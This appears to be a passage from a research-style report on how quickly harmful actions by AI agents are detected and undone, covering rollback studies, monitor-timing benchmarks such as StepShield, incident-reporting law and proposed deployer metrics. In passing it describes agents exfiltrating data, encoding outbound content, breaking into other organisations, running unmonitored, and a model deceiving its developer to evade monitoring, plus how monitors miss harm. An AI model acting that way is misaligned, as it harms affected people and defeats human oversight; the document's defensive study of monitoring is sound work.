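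Waghmare and Sufi saw the same pattern in small text files. Restoring a whole file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later work. Comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version preserved edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Nobody was editing the files during these repairs. In a working shop, the program would have to recheck each record immediately before changing it, or staff would have to avoid editing those records during the repair.

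Selective repair can also miss connections between fields. An employee who saw the wrong address might have changed the delivery charge to match it. The program would restore the address but leave the wrong charge.

A full restore is still the better choice when the log is missing or nobody knows what else the agent changed. If the shop has a good backup but no old values in its log, it can load the backup beside the live database and copy the old addresses across. This keeps most of the staff's work, but it loses any address corrections that employees made between the 09:00 backup and the agent's overwrite.

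### Why late detection makes rollback harder

The longer the agent runs, the more its changes get mixed up with other people's. If staff and the agent choose records independently, the number that both have changed is

records changed by the agent × records edited by staff ÷ all records

Here the overlap is 4,000 × 1,500 ÷ 20,000, or 300. The 4,000 and the 1,500 both grow with time, so the overlap grows with the square of the delay.

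| Time to detection | Records the agent changed | Staff edits a full restore would erase | Records changed by both | Records a person must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 667 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 hours | 2,000 | 750 | 75 | 8 |
| 6 hours | 4,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 30 |
| 12 hours | 8,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 120 |

Doubling the delay from six hours to twelve doubles the work that a full restore would erase and quadruples the conflicts that selective repair leaves for people to resolve. The number of misdirected parcels would also roughly quadruple, because twice as many records are wrong and each has been wrong for twice as long on average. For this kind of error, faster detection also shortens the rollback, so detection and repair aren't really competing priorities.

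### How well researchers have tested rollback

Few researchers have measured whether rollback works. In their survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, even though they ran some searches specifically for rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey also found no measurements of recovery time or lost data to compare with the recovery objectives that organizations set.

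The count is an estimate that combines several kinds of rollback. Interest in rollback is growing: none of the works from before 2025 address it, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. Planarian and Cordon report rollback speeds, but quickly rolling back a private workspace is much easier than repairing a database that people have been using all day.

The most detailed success rates come from Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*. Their system, GuardedAct, lets an AI model repair failing online services. The model proposes actions from a list of five types, such as restarting a service or going back to an earlier configuration. GuardedAct tries each one in a simulation of the system, predicts how much damage it could do to other services, and calculates a score:

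rollback confidence = 1 − (predicted damage ÷ worst predicted damage among the options) × (1 − ease of reversal)

The action runs automatically if the score is at least 0.6; otherwise a person reviews it. Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each, into a test version of a social network.

| Method | Trials in which service recovered | Healthy services damaged | Failed repairs successfully reversed | Mean recovery time |
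|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64% | 25.6% | 55% | 59.6 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 66% | 19.8% | 62% | 60.0 seconds |
| Model limited to five action types | 78% | 14.2% | 70% | 52.6 seconds |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 61.4 seconds |

GuardedAct improved the rollback rate from 55% to 90%, but the two rates cover different actions. It sent people 35% of the actions, mostly hard-to-reverse ones, so the actions it ran itself were easier to undo. Limiting the model to five types of action, without any simulation, also raised the rate from 55% to 70%.

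The recovery time seems to leave out the time actions spent waiting for a person. The simulation took 8.2 seconds on average, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between GuardedAct and the version without it. If the 35% of actions that went to a person had each waited just one minute, the average would have risen by another 21 seconds.

The score can also let a damaging action run automatically. Cai and colleagues rate a return to an earlier configuration at 0.90 for ease of reversal, so that action's overall score can never fall below 0.90, and it would always run automatically, however much damage the simulation predicted. A restart, rated 0.10, runs automatically only if its predicted damage is less than about 44% of the worst option's.

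GuardedAct could reverse 90% of failed repairs, but these were repairs to services, such as restarts and traffic limits, in a single test application. That result is little evidence of how often overwritten customer records can be recovered or messages recalled, so using it as the expected success rate for an agent that works with a company's data would be a mistake.

Several companies now sell products for recovering from agents' mistakes, but independent tests are hard to find. HYCU argues that recovery should preserve legitimate work done since the mistake, which is the right goal, but it supports this with a hypothetical case rather than a measured recovery. Before buying, a deployer could ask the vendor to run the 4,000-record example on a copy of the deployer's database, then count the wrong changes that remain and the staff edits that survive.

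## How benchmarks time detection and recovery

Tests of monitors, like tests of rollback, often don't measure time. In the usual test, a monitor reads recorded trajectories and labels each one harmful or harmless, and researchers count the correct labels. Suppose the shop's agent takes 20 steps to prepare a mailing, and at step 6 it starts copying customers' details to an outside address. One monitor raises an alarm at step 6 and another at step 20. Both labelled the run correctly, so they get the same accuracy score, even though the second alarm came after all the details had been copied.

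Several benchmarks from 2026 also score when a monitor raises the alarm. They define "on time" differently, so a monitor can score well under one definition and badly under another.

### How StepShield scores an alarm

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,429 trajectories of coding agents and marks the first harmful step in each harmful one. It covers six kinds of harm: stealing data, gaining extra permissions, misusing computing power, tampering with software that others install, destroying things, and leaving hidden ways back into a system.

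All the trajectories are synthetic. The researchers listed 127 incident patterns, some from agents they had monitored at work and others from public databases of attacks and AI failures. For each pattern, they had GPT-4o or Claude 3 write matched clean and harmful versions of a task. In the clean version, the agent does the work faithfully. For the harmful version, the prompt named the violation and the step where it should begin. Runs had 3 to 20 steps, and the harm could begin anywhere from the second step to the second-last. Another model then tried to pick out the harmful step, and people with security experience reviewed the results. According to the paper's main text, they reviewed every run, but according to its appendix, they reviewed only the disputed runs and a fifth of the rest.

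The benchmark has three timing measures. If *r* is the first harmful step and *d* is the step of the monitor's first alarm, they are:

Early Intervention Rate = harmful runs where *d* is between *r* and *r* + 3 ÷ harmful runs with any alarm

Intervention Gap = average of (*d* − *r*), over harmful runs with any alarm

Tokens Saved = average of (tokens from step *d* to the end ÷ tokens from step *r* to the end), over harmful runs where *d* is not before *r*

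The monitor sees each action before it runs, so an alarm at step *r* has a gap of zero and saves everything. Here is how five harmful runs of 12 equally long steps would score:

| Run | First harmful step | First alarm | Gap | In the window? | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Yes | 63% |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 7 | No, late | 22% |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | −7 | No, early | – |
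| 5 | 7 | None | – | – | – |

The monitor's recall is 80%, its Early Intervention Rate is 50%, and it saves 62% of tokens. Its average gap of 0.75 steps is misleadingly small because an alarm seven steps late cancels one seven steps early. The missed run doesn't affect any of the three timing measures, but multiplying recall by the Early Intervention Rate accounts for it. The result is 80% × 50% = 40%, meaning that the monitor catches two harmful runs in five in time. This product is the best single number for comparing monitors on the benchmark.

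Another weakness of Tokens Saved is that it treats all text alike. A command that deletes a database may be only a few tokens long, so a monitor could save 95% of the tokens even if it stopped the agent after all the data had been deleted.

### What StepShield found

The main results come from 216 runs, half of them harmful, built on incident patterns that the researchers hadn't used to develop the monitors.

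| Monitor | Recall | Early Intervention Rate | Harmful runs caught in the window | Average gap in steps | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 20% | −5.0 | 77.8% |
| 23 kinds of behaviour rule | 24.1% | 8% | 2% | −5.3 | 25.0% |
| Text patterns, with a language model for unclear steps | 75.9% | 40% | 30% | −2.7 | 44.4% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 89% | 85% | −0.4 | 5.6% |

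The monitor that matches text against 847 patterns flagged 86% of harmful runs, but only 23% of those alarms fell in the window, so it caught about 20% of harmful runs in time. Felicia and colleagues estimate that alarms at random steps would fall in the window 24% of the time. Flagging every run at a random step would therefore have caught more harmful runs in time than the monitor did. That estimate may be too low. If the test runs followed the published rules for length and starting step, a random alarm would fall in the window about a third of the time, and the patterns would be clearly worse than chance.

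This monitor's alarms came five steps before the harm on average, because ordinary code happened to match a pattern. Most of the alarms came too soon, although the paper's name for the result, the "Forensics Trap", suggests alarms that are useful only for an investigation afterwards. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have prevented most of the harm, but it would also have stopped 78% of the clean runs.

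The language model, which judged each step together with the five before it, did far better. It caught 85% of harmful runs in the window and wrongly flagged 6 of 108 clean ones. Three security engineers who read 100 harmful runs step by step reached an Early Intervention Rate of 92%, close to the model's 89%. The model was weakest on runs where the agent quietly gained permissions (72%) or stole data (78%), though each kind of harm had only about 18 runs.

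Felicia and colleagues consider GPT-4.1-mini the most cost-effective choice. I think most deployers would do better with OpenAI's o4-mini, another model in the study. It missed more harmful runs (12%), but 97% of its detections were in the window, so it also caught 85% in time. It wrongly flagged only one clean run in 108, and this low rate of false alerts matters because real harm is rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be real, but they assume that 8.1% of runs are harmful. In the earlier example of a company with ten harmful sessions in 100,000 a day, fewer than one in 500 of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be real. It would raise about 5,600 false alerts a day, against about 900 for o4-mini.

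### How far to trust the numbers

The biggest reason for caution is that the same GPT-4.1-mini monitor did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, reported in the paper's appendix. Its recall was 62% and its Early Intervention Rate was 59%, so it caught only 37% of harmful runs in time. It also wrongly flagged 36.4% of clean runs. Felicia and colleagues argue that the clean runs in this set were artificially hard for a language model. That could explain the false alarms, but not the drop in recall, which depends only on the harmful runs. A deployer can't know which set is more like its own agents' work, so the benchmark supports only a range of 37% to 85% for the share of harmful runs caught in time.

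The harmful runs may also be easier to read than real ones. A model wrote each run to specification, with one violation at a chosen step and tidier outputs than real systems produce. In the July attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, agents encoded much of what they sent.

Real runs are also much longer than the benchmark's, which average about 13 steps. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into other companies lasted 10 to 34 hours. On the larger set, the language model's Early Intervention Rate fell from 71% in runs of up to 8 steps to 47% in runs of 15 to 20. Part of that fall is because a four-step window covers half of an eight-step run, so random alarms hit it more often than in a longer run. But nothing in the results suggests that the monitor would do well in a run of a thousand steps.

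The three-step window suits some kinds of harm but not others. If an agent is about to delete a database, an alarm one step later is too late to prevent the deletion. On the larger set, only 34% of the language model's detections came within one step of the first harmful step, and 91% came within ten. For the shop's wrong addresses, a ten-step delay would be acceptable, since it would last 30 seconds and add ten bad records. The paper defends its window partly by citing a survey of intrusion detection from 2000, which can't show how many steps an AI agent takes while somebody responds.

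Measuring a delay in steps also hides how long it lasts. Three steps take the shop's agent nine seconds, but a coding agent that runs a ten-minute test at every step would need half an hour and get the same score.

A gap of zero also assumes that the agent waits for the monitor. The monitor in *NEXUS* (2026) takes about 0.2 milliseconds per decision, so waiting for it barely slows the agent. The language model in StepShield took between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds. If an agent sent ten database commands a second without waiting, it could be seven steps further on before the monitor had judged the first. Neither kind of delay includes the time an alert waits for a person, which accounted for 31 of the shop's 45 minutes.

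### Where to put the deadline

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets a deadline for alarms that depends on the harm. It marks the first visible sign of risk, the first violation, and the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. That last step is the deadline, so an alarm at or before it counts as a success and a later one counts as a miss. The benchmark uses this deadline because people can disagree about when the evidence became strong enough to justify an alarm, whereas the irreversible action is in the record.

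*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) requires the first alarm to fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. In one of its roughly 6,200 transcripts, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails out the stolen passwords at message 68. A first alarm at message 25 counts, but one at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

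Suppose a run has its first harmful step at 6 and its last preventable step at 12. The three rules would score a first alarm like this:

| First alarm | Felicia and colleagues | Pramod and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Early, no credit | Early, no credit | Harm prevented |
| Step 7 | In time | In time | Harm prevented |
| Step 11 | Late | In time | Harm prevented |
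| Step 14 | Late | Late | Missed |

Benchmarks differ most in how they treat early alarms. *SafetyDrift* (2026) counts them as a strength, reporting that its monitor gives an average of 3.7 steps of warning before a violation. StepShield would give those alarms no credit. An early alarm could mean that the monitor recognized preparation for harm or that it reacted to something innocent. The harmful run alone can't show which, but clean runs of the same task can, because a monitor that reacts to innocent details will flag those too.

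The deadline used by Gu and colleagues only makes sense alongside a false-positive rate, because under their rule a monitor that flagged every run at the first step would prevent all the harm. One existing monitor, ShieldAgent, came close, letting through only 4.7% of harmful runs but flagging 65% of safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let through 18% of harmful runs and flagged 17.5% of safe ones. The larger version of the StepSafe monitor let through 21.7% and flagged about 25%.

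With that addition, I would choose their rule, since a deployer mainly wants to know whether the alarm came while it could still help. But the rule is hard to apply to harm that builds up slowly. For example, the shop's agent wrote 1,000 wrong addresses, and each had its own last preventable step. Gu and colleagues also had an AI model place the labels and a second model check them.

Their results suggest that late alarms are a smaller problem in current tests than the arguments for these benchmarks imply. For 12 of the 14 monitors, counting late alarms as misses changed recall by no more than 2.3 percentage points. The runs were short, so monitors had few chances to be late. One exception was Qwen3Guard, which flagged 43.7% of harmful runs but only 24.4% in time, so ordinary recall greatly overstated its performance.

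Results may differ for longer attacks. Pramod and colleagues tested attacks in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. The better monitors did well on the standard measures, but every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm within the window.

### What to do with missed cases

StepShield leaves missed runs out of its timing averages, so a monitor can get a better average by missing the hard ones. Some benchmarks instead count each miss as the longest possible delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) does this in a test of an agent that plays a moon-landing game. The agent isn't a language model, but the scoring problem is the same. A fault begins at step 166 of a 500-step game, so a detector that never raises an alarm gets a delay of 334 steps.

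The detector that did best on another common measure, how well its scores separated faulty moments from normal ones, was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its mean delay was 272 steps, compared with 49 for the fastest detector. It gave faulty moments higher scores, but its alarm threshold was the highest score in a set of normal games, and the faults often didn't reach it. For one kind of fault, its mean delay was the full 334 steps, the same as if it had never raised an alarm.

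This method is flawed because the average depends on how long the test lasts. Suppose a detector detects eight out of ten faults, each after 10 steps, and misses the other two. Its mean delay is 10 steps if the misses are left out, and 75 if each miss is entered as 334. If the games were 1,000 steps longer and the detector still missed the same two faults, the mean including misses would be 275, even though the detector's behavior hadn't changed.

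Recording misses at the maximum time is still better than dropping them, because dropping them would let a detector improve its average by not raising an alert. But a mean of 75 steps could come from two misses or from ten slow detections, which need different fixes. A benchmark should report the share missed separately, or use the survival curve described earlier.

### How studies time recovery

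Far fewer studies time what happens after an alarm. One study, by Or, splits each recovery into detection, decision and execution, though the starting point of its MTTR-A metric is unclear. The split is useful because different delays need different remedies. At OpenAI on 27 June, for instance, most of the delay came from the decision to let the run continue.

The experiment is less informative. In 200 runs, a small program searched news articles. It declared a fault when the best match scored below 0.6, or occasionally at random, and then chose one of four repairs at random, with some more likely than others.

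| Repair | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Try the tool again | 42 | 4.5 seconds |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.9 seconds |
| Roll back | 44 | 7.0 seconds |
| Ask a person to approve | 21 | 12.2 seconds |

The overall median was 6.2 seconds, most of it spent on execution. But the delays for deciding and executing were simulated. The experimenter chose the 12 seconds for human approval, so it doesn't show how fast people respond. The rollbacks also didn't undo changes in any outside system.

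Or also reports that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrections, a figure that comes from misreading the paper's own formula. Recovery took 6.21 seconds and the time between faults was 6.73 seconds, so corrections took about 48% of the time, or 92% if the time between faults includes recovery.

"Recovery" can also mean finishing a task by another route. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, tested 19 scenarios, several with failing tools. In one, the email service fails after an agent has paid a refund, and the system sends the confirmation by text message instead. The test counts silent failures, which is valuable, but that scenario does not test whether the refund was right or how to recover the money if it wasn't.

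### Errors that agents correct themselves

An agent sometimes fixes its own mistake before anyone could respond. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) built the ReInBench dataset from 1,259 recorded runs. They marked where each error began, where the agent visibly noticed it, and where the agent had fixed it. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

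| | Computer tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Errors the agent corrected | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to correction | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The medians cover only errors that the agents corrected, so they have the same flaw as detection times that leave out misses. If uncorrected errors were included, the web tasks would have no median, because agents did not fix most errors on those tasks within the recorded run. The median for computer tasks would fall among the slowest corrections.

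The correction rate also depends on the model. On computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66%. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they fixed every error, but only 18% when they fixed some, about the same as when they fixed none (21%).

These results are a reason to delay some alarms. If a monitor had raised an alarm at the start of every error on the computer tasks, more than half of the alarms would have been for errors that the agent was about to fix. At least half of the corrections came within two steps, so waiting two steps would have avoided over a quarter of all the alarms. Alarms for the lasting errors would have come two steps later. For the shop's agent, two steps take six seconds, and no employee would have responded that quickly even to an immediate alarm.

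Waiting makes sense only for actions that are easy to reverse, such as writing a wrong address that the agent corrects two steps later. The system should still log every error immediately, including those the agent fixes, because another program may have read the wrong address before the correction.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict which errors would last. Depending on the model, their method identified 59% to 75% of them, so a deployer that silenced the alerts for all other errors would miss 25% to 41% of those that needed attention. Deployers would do better to use the predictions to decide which alerts people read first. The study didn't test any interventions, so it can't show whether outside help would have fixed the lasting errors or disrupted the agent.

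Most importantly, these were ordinary mistakes in tasks such as filling in forms and editing spreadsheets. An agent that clicks the wrong field soon gets feedback that something is wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had nothing to correct because their actions were succeeding. High rates of self-correction on office tasks therefore do not justify delaying an alarm about stolen credentials.

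### A fuller benchmark

None of these tests follows a harmful action all the way from onset to a checked repair. One that did could work like this:

1. Engineers copy the shop's customer database, order system, email and warehouse software into a test environment that no message or payment can leave.
2. A script plays out a working day in which simulated customers place orders, staff edit records and other agents do their normal jobs.
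3. The engineers run the day once without any harm and save the result as the correct final state.
4. They run it again and plant a harmful action at a random time. On some days they plant only a harmless lookalike, or an error that the agent soon corrects.
5. Employees who have other work to do respond with their usual tools. They don't know what the engineers have planted, or when.
6. A shared clock records the onset, first alert, recognition, containment and completed rollback. If nobody notices the action, the benchmark records it as still undetected at the end of the day.
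7. A program compares the final state with the correct one.

The last step keeps a fast but incomplete repair from scoring well. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 wrong addresses and staff declare the repair finished after two hours. The program finds that 30 addresses are still wrong, 45 genuine edits by staff have disappeared, and 12 customers whose parcels went astray have had no replacement. The benchmark should record two hours as the time until staff thought they had finished, record the remaining errors, and keep timing until staff have dealt with all of them.

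The comparison will need some human judgment. Mittag and colleagues pair each faulty game with a fault-free one that starts from the same conditions, and point out that the two can diverge once the fault changes what the agent does. In the shop, a customer whose parcel is missing might cancel a second order. The databases would then differ even though the cancellation is neither an error nor lost work, and a person would have to separate such cases from the real damage.

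Tests of automated IT operations, in which AI agents look after computer systems, already have much of what is needed to time detection and recovery. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists four such tests (ITBench, AIOpsLab, SREGym and SRE-Marathon) that run agents against live systems with background noise. It also lists two general tests, τ²-Bench and Gaia2, in which another actor or the passage of time changes data the agent is using.

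| Part of the benchmark | What exists | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Working system with background activity | Tests of IT operations | Business data, such as orders and customer records |
| Other people changing the same data | τ²-Bench and Gaia2 | Staff edits that a careless repair would erase |
| Harm with a known start | Marked steps in StepShield's written runs | Harmful actions that really change the system |
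| Clock time for each stage | Recovery times in seconds, as in the GuardedAct experiments | Separate times for first alert and recognition |
| Human responders | A simulated approval delay in MTTR-A | Real employees with other work to do |
| Comparison with the correct state | Checks for lost rows in the database-recovery tests | Lost edits, and effects outside the database |

In a test of IT operations, the agent usually diagnoses or repairs a fault that somebody else planted, and the fault often makes a service fail visibly. In the tests covered here, the main difference is that an agent causes the harm. The service may also keep running normally, and noticing that something is wrong is part of the test.

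Including human responders would make the benchmark slow. At one run per working day, 20 runs would take a month, and even if no harmful action were missed in them, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The engineers could instead test the automatic parts separately, on thousands of runs without people, and use the slower runs only to measure how staff handle the alerts. To combine the two sets of results, staff would need to see false alerts as often as the monitor produces them in normal use. An employee who gets one alert a day, and knows it may be a test, will read it much sooner than one who gets 200.

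## What deployers should report

Few deployers have to report how quickly they detect and undo harmful actions by their agents. Laws on AI incidents mostly apply to companies that build models or sell finished systems. These laws set deadlines for reporting an incident to an authority after someone has noticed it, but none limits how long detection may take.

### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or access to essential services. An incident is serious if it kills someone or badly harms their health, causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, breaks laws that protect fundamental rights, or does serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that corrects a shop's customer records would almost certainly fall outside these rules.

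The main duty to report falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider has 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", meaning one that harms people in several EU countries.

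The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to tell the provider "immediately", and then the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance (2025) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer in that time, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The Commission had still not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026.

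Most of this is not yet in effect. Amendments that the European Union published in July 2026 postponed the deployer's duties and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Both now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 was not postponed, but it probably applies to little until the classification rules start. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

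California and New York require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not cover a shop that rents such a model.

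The threshold for an incident is also very high. California's definition includes a catastrophe that has happened, or a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In New York, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack on Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds. It might have qualified under another of New York's categories, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

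Older laws on data and networks apply to far more deployers. If the shop's agent emailed customers' details to a stranger, EU data-protection law (the GDPR) would give the shop 72 hours to report it. Aissist, which sells customer-service agents, points out that this deadline runs alongside any others. The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, requires organizations in sectors such as energy and transport to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification.

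| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What starts the clock | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Awareness | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deployer | "Immediately" (24 hours in the draft guidance) | Identifying the incident | December 2027 or August 2028 |
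| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developer | "Without undue delay" | No fixed start | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | January 2027 |
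| GDPR | Organization responsible for the personal data | 72 hours | Awareness | May 2018 |
| NIS2 | Organizations in listed sectors | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Awareness | October 2024, through national laws |

The third row comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the reporting template that the Commission has published for this article.

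One incident can fall under several of these rules. If NIS2 or the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial firms, already requires a report, the draft guidance limits the AI Act report to violations of fundamental rights. A power company whose agent caused a blackout would therefore report the blackout under NIS2. The EU has proposed a single place to file reports, but a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects it to have a limited effect because some duties would stay outside it.

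The AI Act may also make quick repairs legally difficult. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and edited logs as possible alterations, and the first two are common ways to fix a system. A provider that wants to repair an agent within minutes should first copy the agent's logs and settings.

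### When the clock starts

Every fixed deadline in the table starts when somebody knows about the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The oldest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, and staff found it in August. Under a rule that allows 15 days from discovery, a report in late August would have been on time even though it came seven months after the break-in. A company that noticed an incident within an hour but took 16 days to report it would have broken the same rule.

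New York's wording is the hardest to exploit, because the reporting period can start before a company has determined that an incident occurred. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using a server to reach other parts of the network, but decided the run could continue. If the incident had been serious enough for the law to apply, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't determine that an incident had occurred until 5 July. A regulator could have answered that the facts already supported a reasonable belief on 27 June.

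The AI Act is not entirely clear about whose awareness starts the reporting deadline. Article 73 says the deadline runs from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the draft guidance mostly refers to the provider. If the deployer's awareness counts, and the deployer takes its full 24 hours to tell the provider about a blackout, the provider has one day left to report instead of two.

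A deployer that discovers an incident late may also have lost the evidence. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer deleted its logs after six months and took seven to notice an incident, it would already have deleted the record of how the incident began.

The state reports won't reveal much about detection either. Both states' forms must include the date of the incident, but neither law requires the date of discovery. An official could still work out a range for how long discovery took. If a Californian developer meets the 15-day deadline and reports on 30 June that an incident began on 1 March, the developer took between 106 and 121 days to discover it. New York's law lets its regulator consider requiring more information about incidents after they happen, so the regulator could ask for the times of onset, first alert and recognition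 without a new law.

Fines give companies little reason to look harder for incidents, because the fines are small relative to revenue and a company that never discovers an incident has nothing to report. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue.

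### Eight figures for a deployer's report

The following figures are a proposal, not an existing standard. None of them is an average, because one long incident can dominate an average and undetected incidents are left out of it. "Actions" means tool calls that change data, send something or spend money, so searches don't count.

| Figure | Definition | Denominator | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
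| 1. Actions taken | Number of actions by each agent | None | Count harmless calls too, so that harm per action looks rare |
| 2. Share monitored | Actions whose full input a monitor read | All actions | Leave out agents that nobody registered |
| 3. Drills noticed | Seeded drills recognized within a minute, an hour and a day | All drills planted at least that long ago | Plant easy drills, or warn the staff |
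| 4. Who noticed first | Monitor, employee, customer or other outsider | All real incidents recognized in the period | Credit the employee who opened a customer's complaint |
| 5. First alert to recognition | Share within an hour and a day, and the longest | All real incidents recognized in the period | Close old alerts in bulk and count from a later one |
| 6. Recognition to containment | Share within ten minutes and an hour, and the longest | The same incidents, including any still running | Declare an incident only after the agent has stopped |
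| 7. Reversibility | Actions that staff can restore exactly, can only compensate for, or can't recover | All actions | Count an undo that nobody has tested |
| 8. Restore tests | Share that succeeded, time taken and data lost | All tests begun | Restore a small copy that nobody is using |

The denominator of the second figure needs the most care. If a deployer counts actions with the same software that feeds its monitor, an agent running outside that software is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so reported coverage can be 100% even though that agent is unmonitored. This count would have left out the Anthropic employee's agent that ran unmonitored. The deployer should instead take the total from the systems its agents change, such as the database's audit log and the payment processor's statement. Any change that matches no known agent or employee then appears as a gap in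 coverage.

Deployers should report figures 5 and 6 together because both depend on the date of recognition, which the deployer decides. As in OpenAI's first compromise, moving that date shortens one interval and lengthens the other by the same amount. A reader who has both figures can add them and get the same total whichever date the deployer chooses.

Bulk closing is harder to spot. If staff close an alert unread and a customer complains a month later, the deployer might record the complaint as the first alert. An auditor could check for this by searching the old alerts for each incident. The report should also include how many alerts have waited more than a day, because an incident still in the queue can't appear in figure 5. OpenAI's 30-minute targets would fit here, though they start only when a monitor flags something.

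The definition of containment needs a rule for relapses like OpenAI's in July. A deployer could reopen an incident if the same kind of harm returns within a month, and measure the time to containment from when the harm was first recognized.

Somebody outside the monitoring team should choose what to plant in drills and give the list to a third person beforehand, so that the deployer can't leave out a drill that goes badly. The deployer should also report false alerts for the same period. The table includes the limit "at least that long ago" because the result would be too high if the shop counted a drill planted two hours ago as noticed within a day when staff had found it, but left it out when they hadn't.

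Staff should start a restore test without knowing which backup is clean, as in a real incident, so that the test includes the search for the last good state. They should also compare the restored data with a known correct version before calling the test a success.

### A sample report

Suppose the shop publishes these figures for one quarter. It ran 20 drills for each class of action: wrong addresses, wrong refunds, and messages that sent one customer's details to another.

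| Class of action | Actions | Read by a monitor | Drills noticed within a minute | Within an hour | Within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 1,700,000 (85%) | 94% | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Compensable | 240,000 (12%) | 92% | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Irrecoverable | 60,000 (3%) | 50% | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All | 2,000,000 | 92% | 35% | 70% | 90% |

| Other figures | Result |
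|---|---|
| Real incidents recognized | 12 |
| Who noticed first | Monitor 5, employees 3, customers 3, courier company 1 |
| First alert to recognition | 7 within an hour, 10 within a day, longest 9 days |
| Recognition to containment | 10 within ten minutes, 11 within an hour, longest 3 hours |
| Alerts unread for more than a day at the end of the quarter | 140 |
| False alerts | 2,730, or 30 a day |
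| Restore tests | 3 of 4 succeeded; the fourth backup lacked the warehouse's data |
| Time taken by successful tests | 2 hours 10 minutes, 2 hours 40 minutes, 3 hours 5 minutes |
| Most data lost in a successful test | 12 minutes of orders |

The third row of the first table shows a serious problem, even though the totals look respectable. Half of the shop's irrecoverable actions went unread, and staff missed a quarter of the drills that imitated them. Because there were only 20 drills, the true miss rate for such messages could plausibly be as high as 46%. A monitor on outgoing messages, or a delay before they are sent, would be the obvious next safeguard to add.

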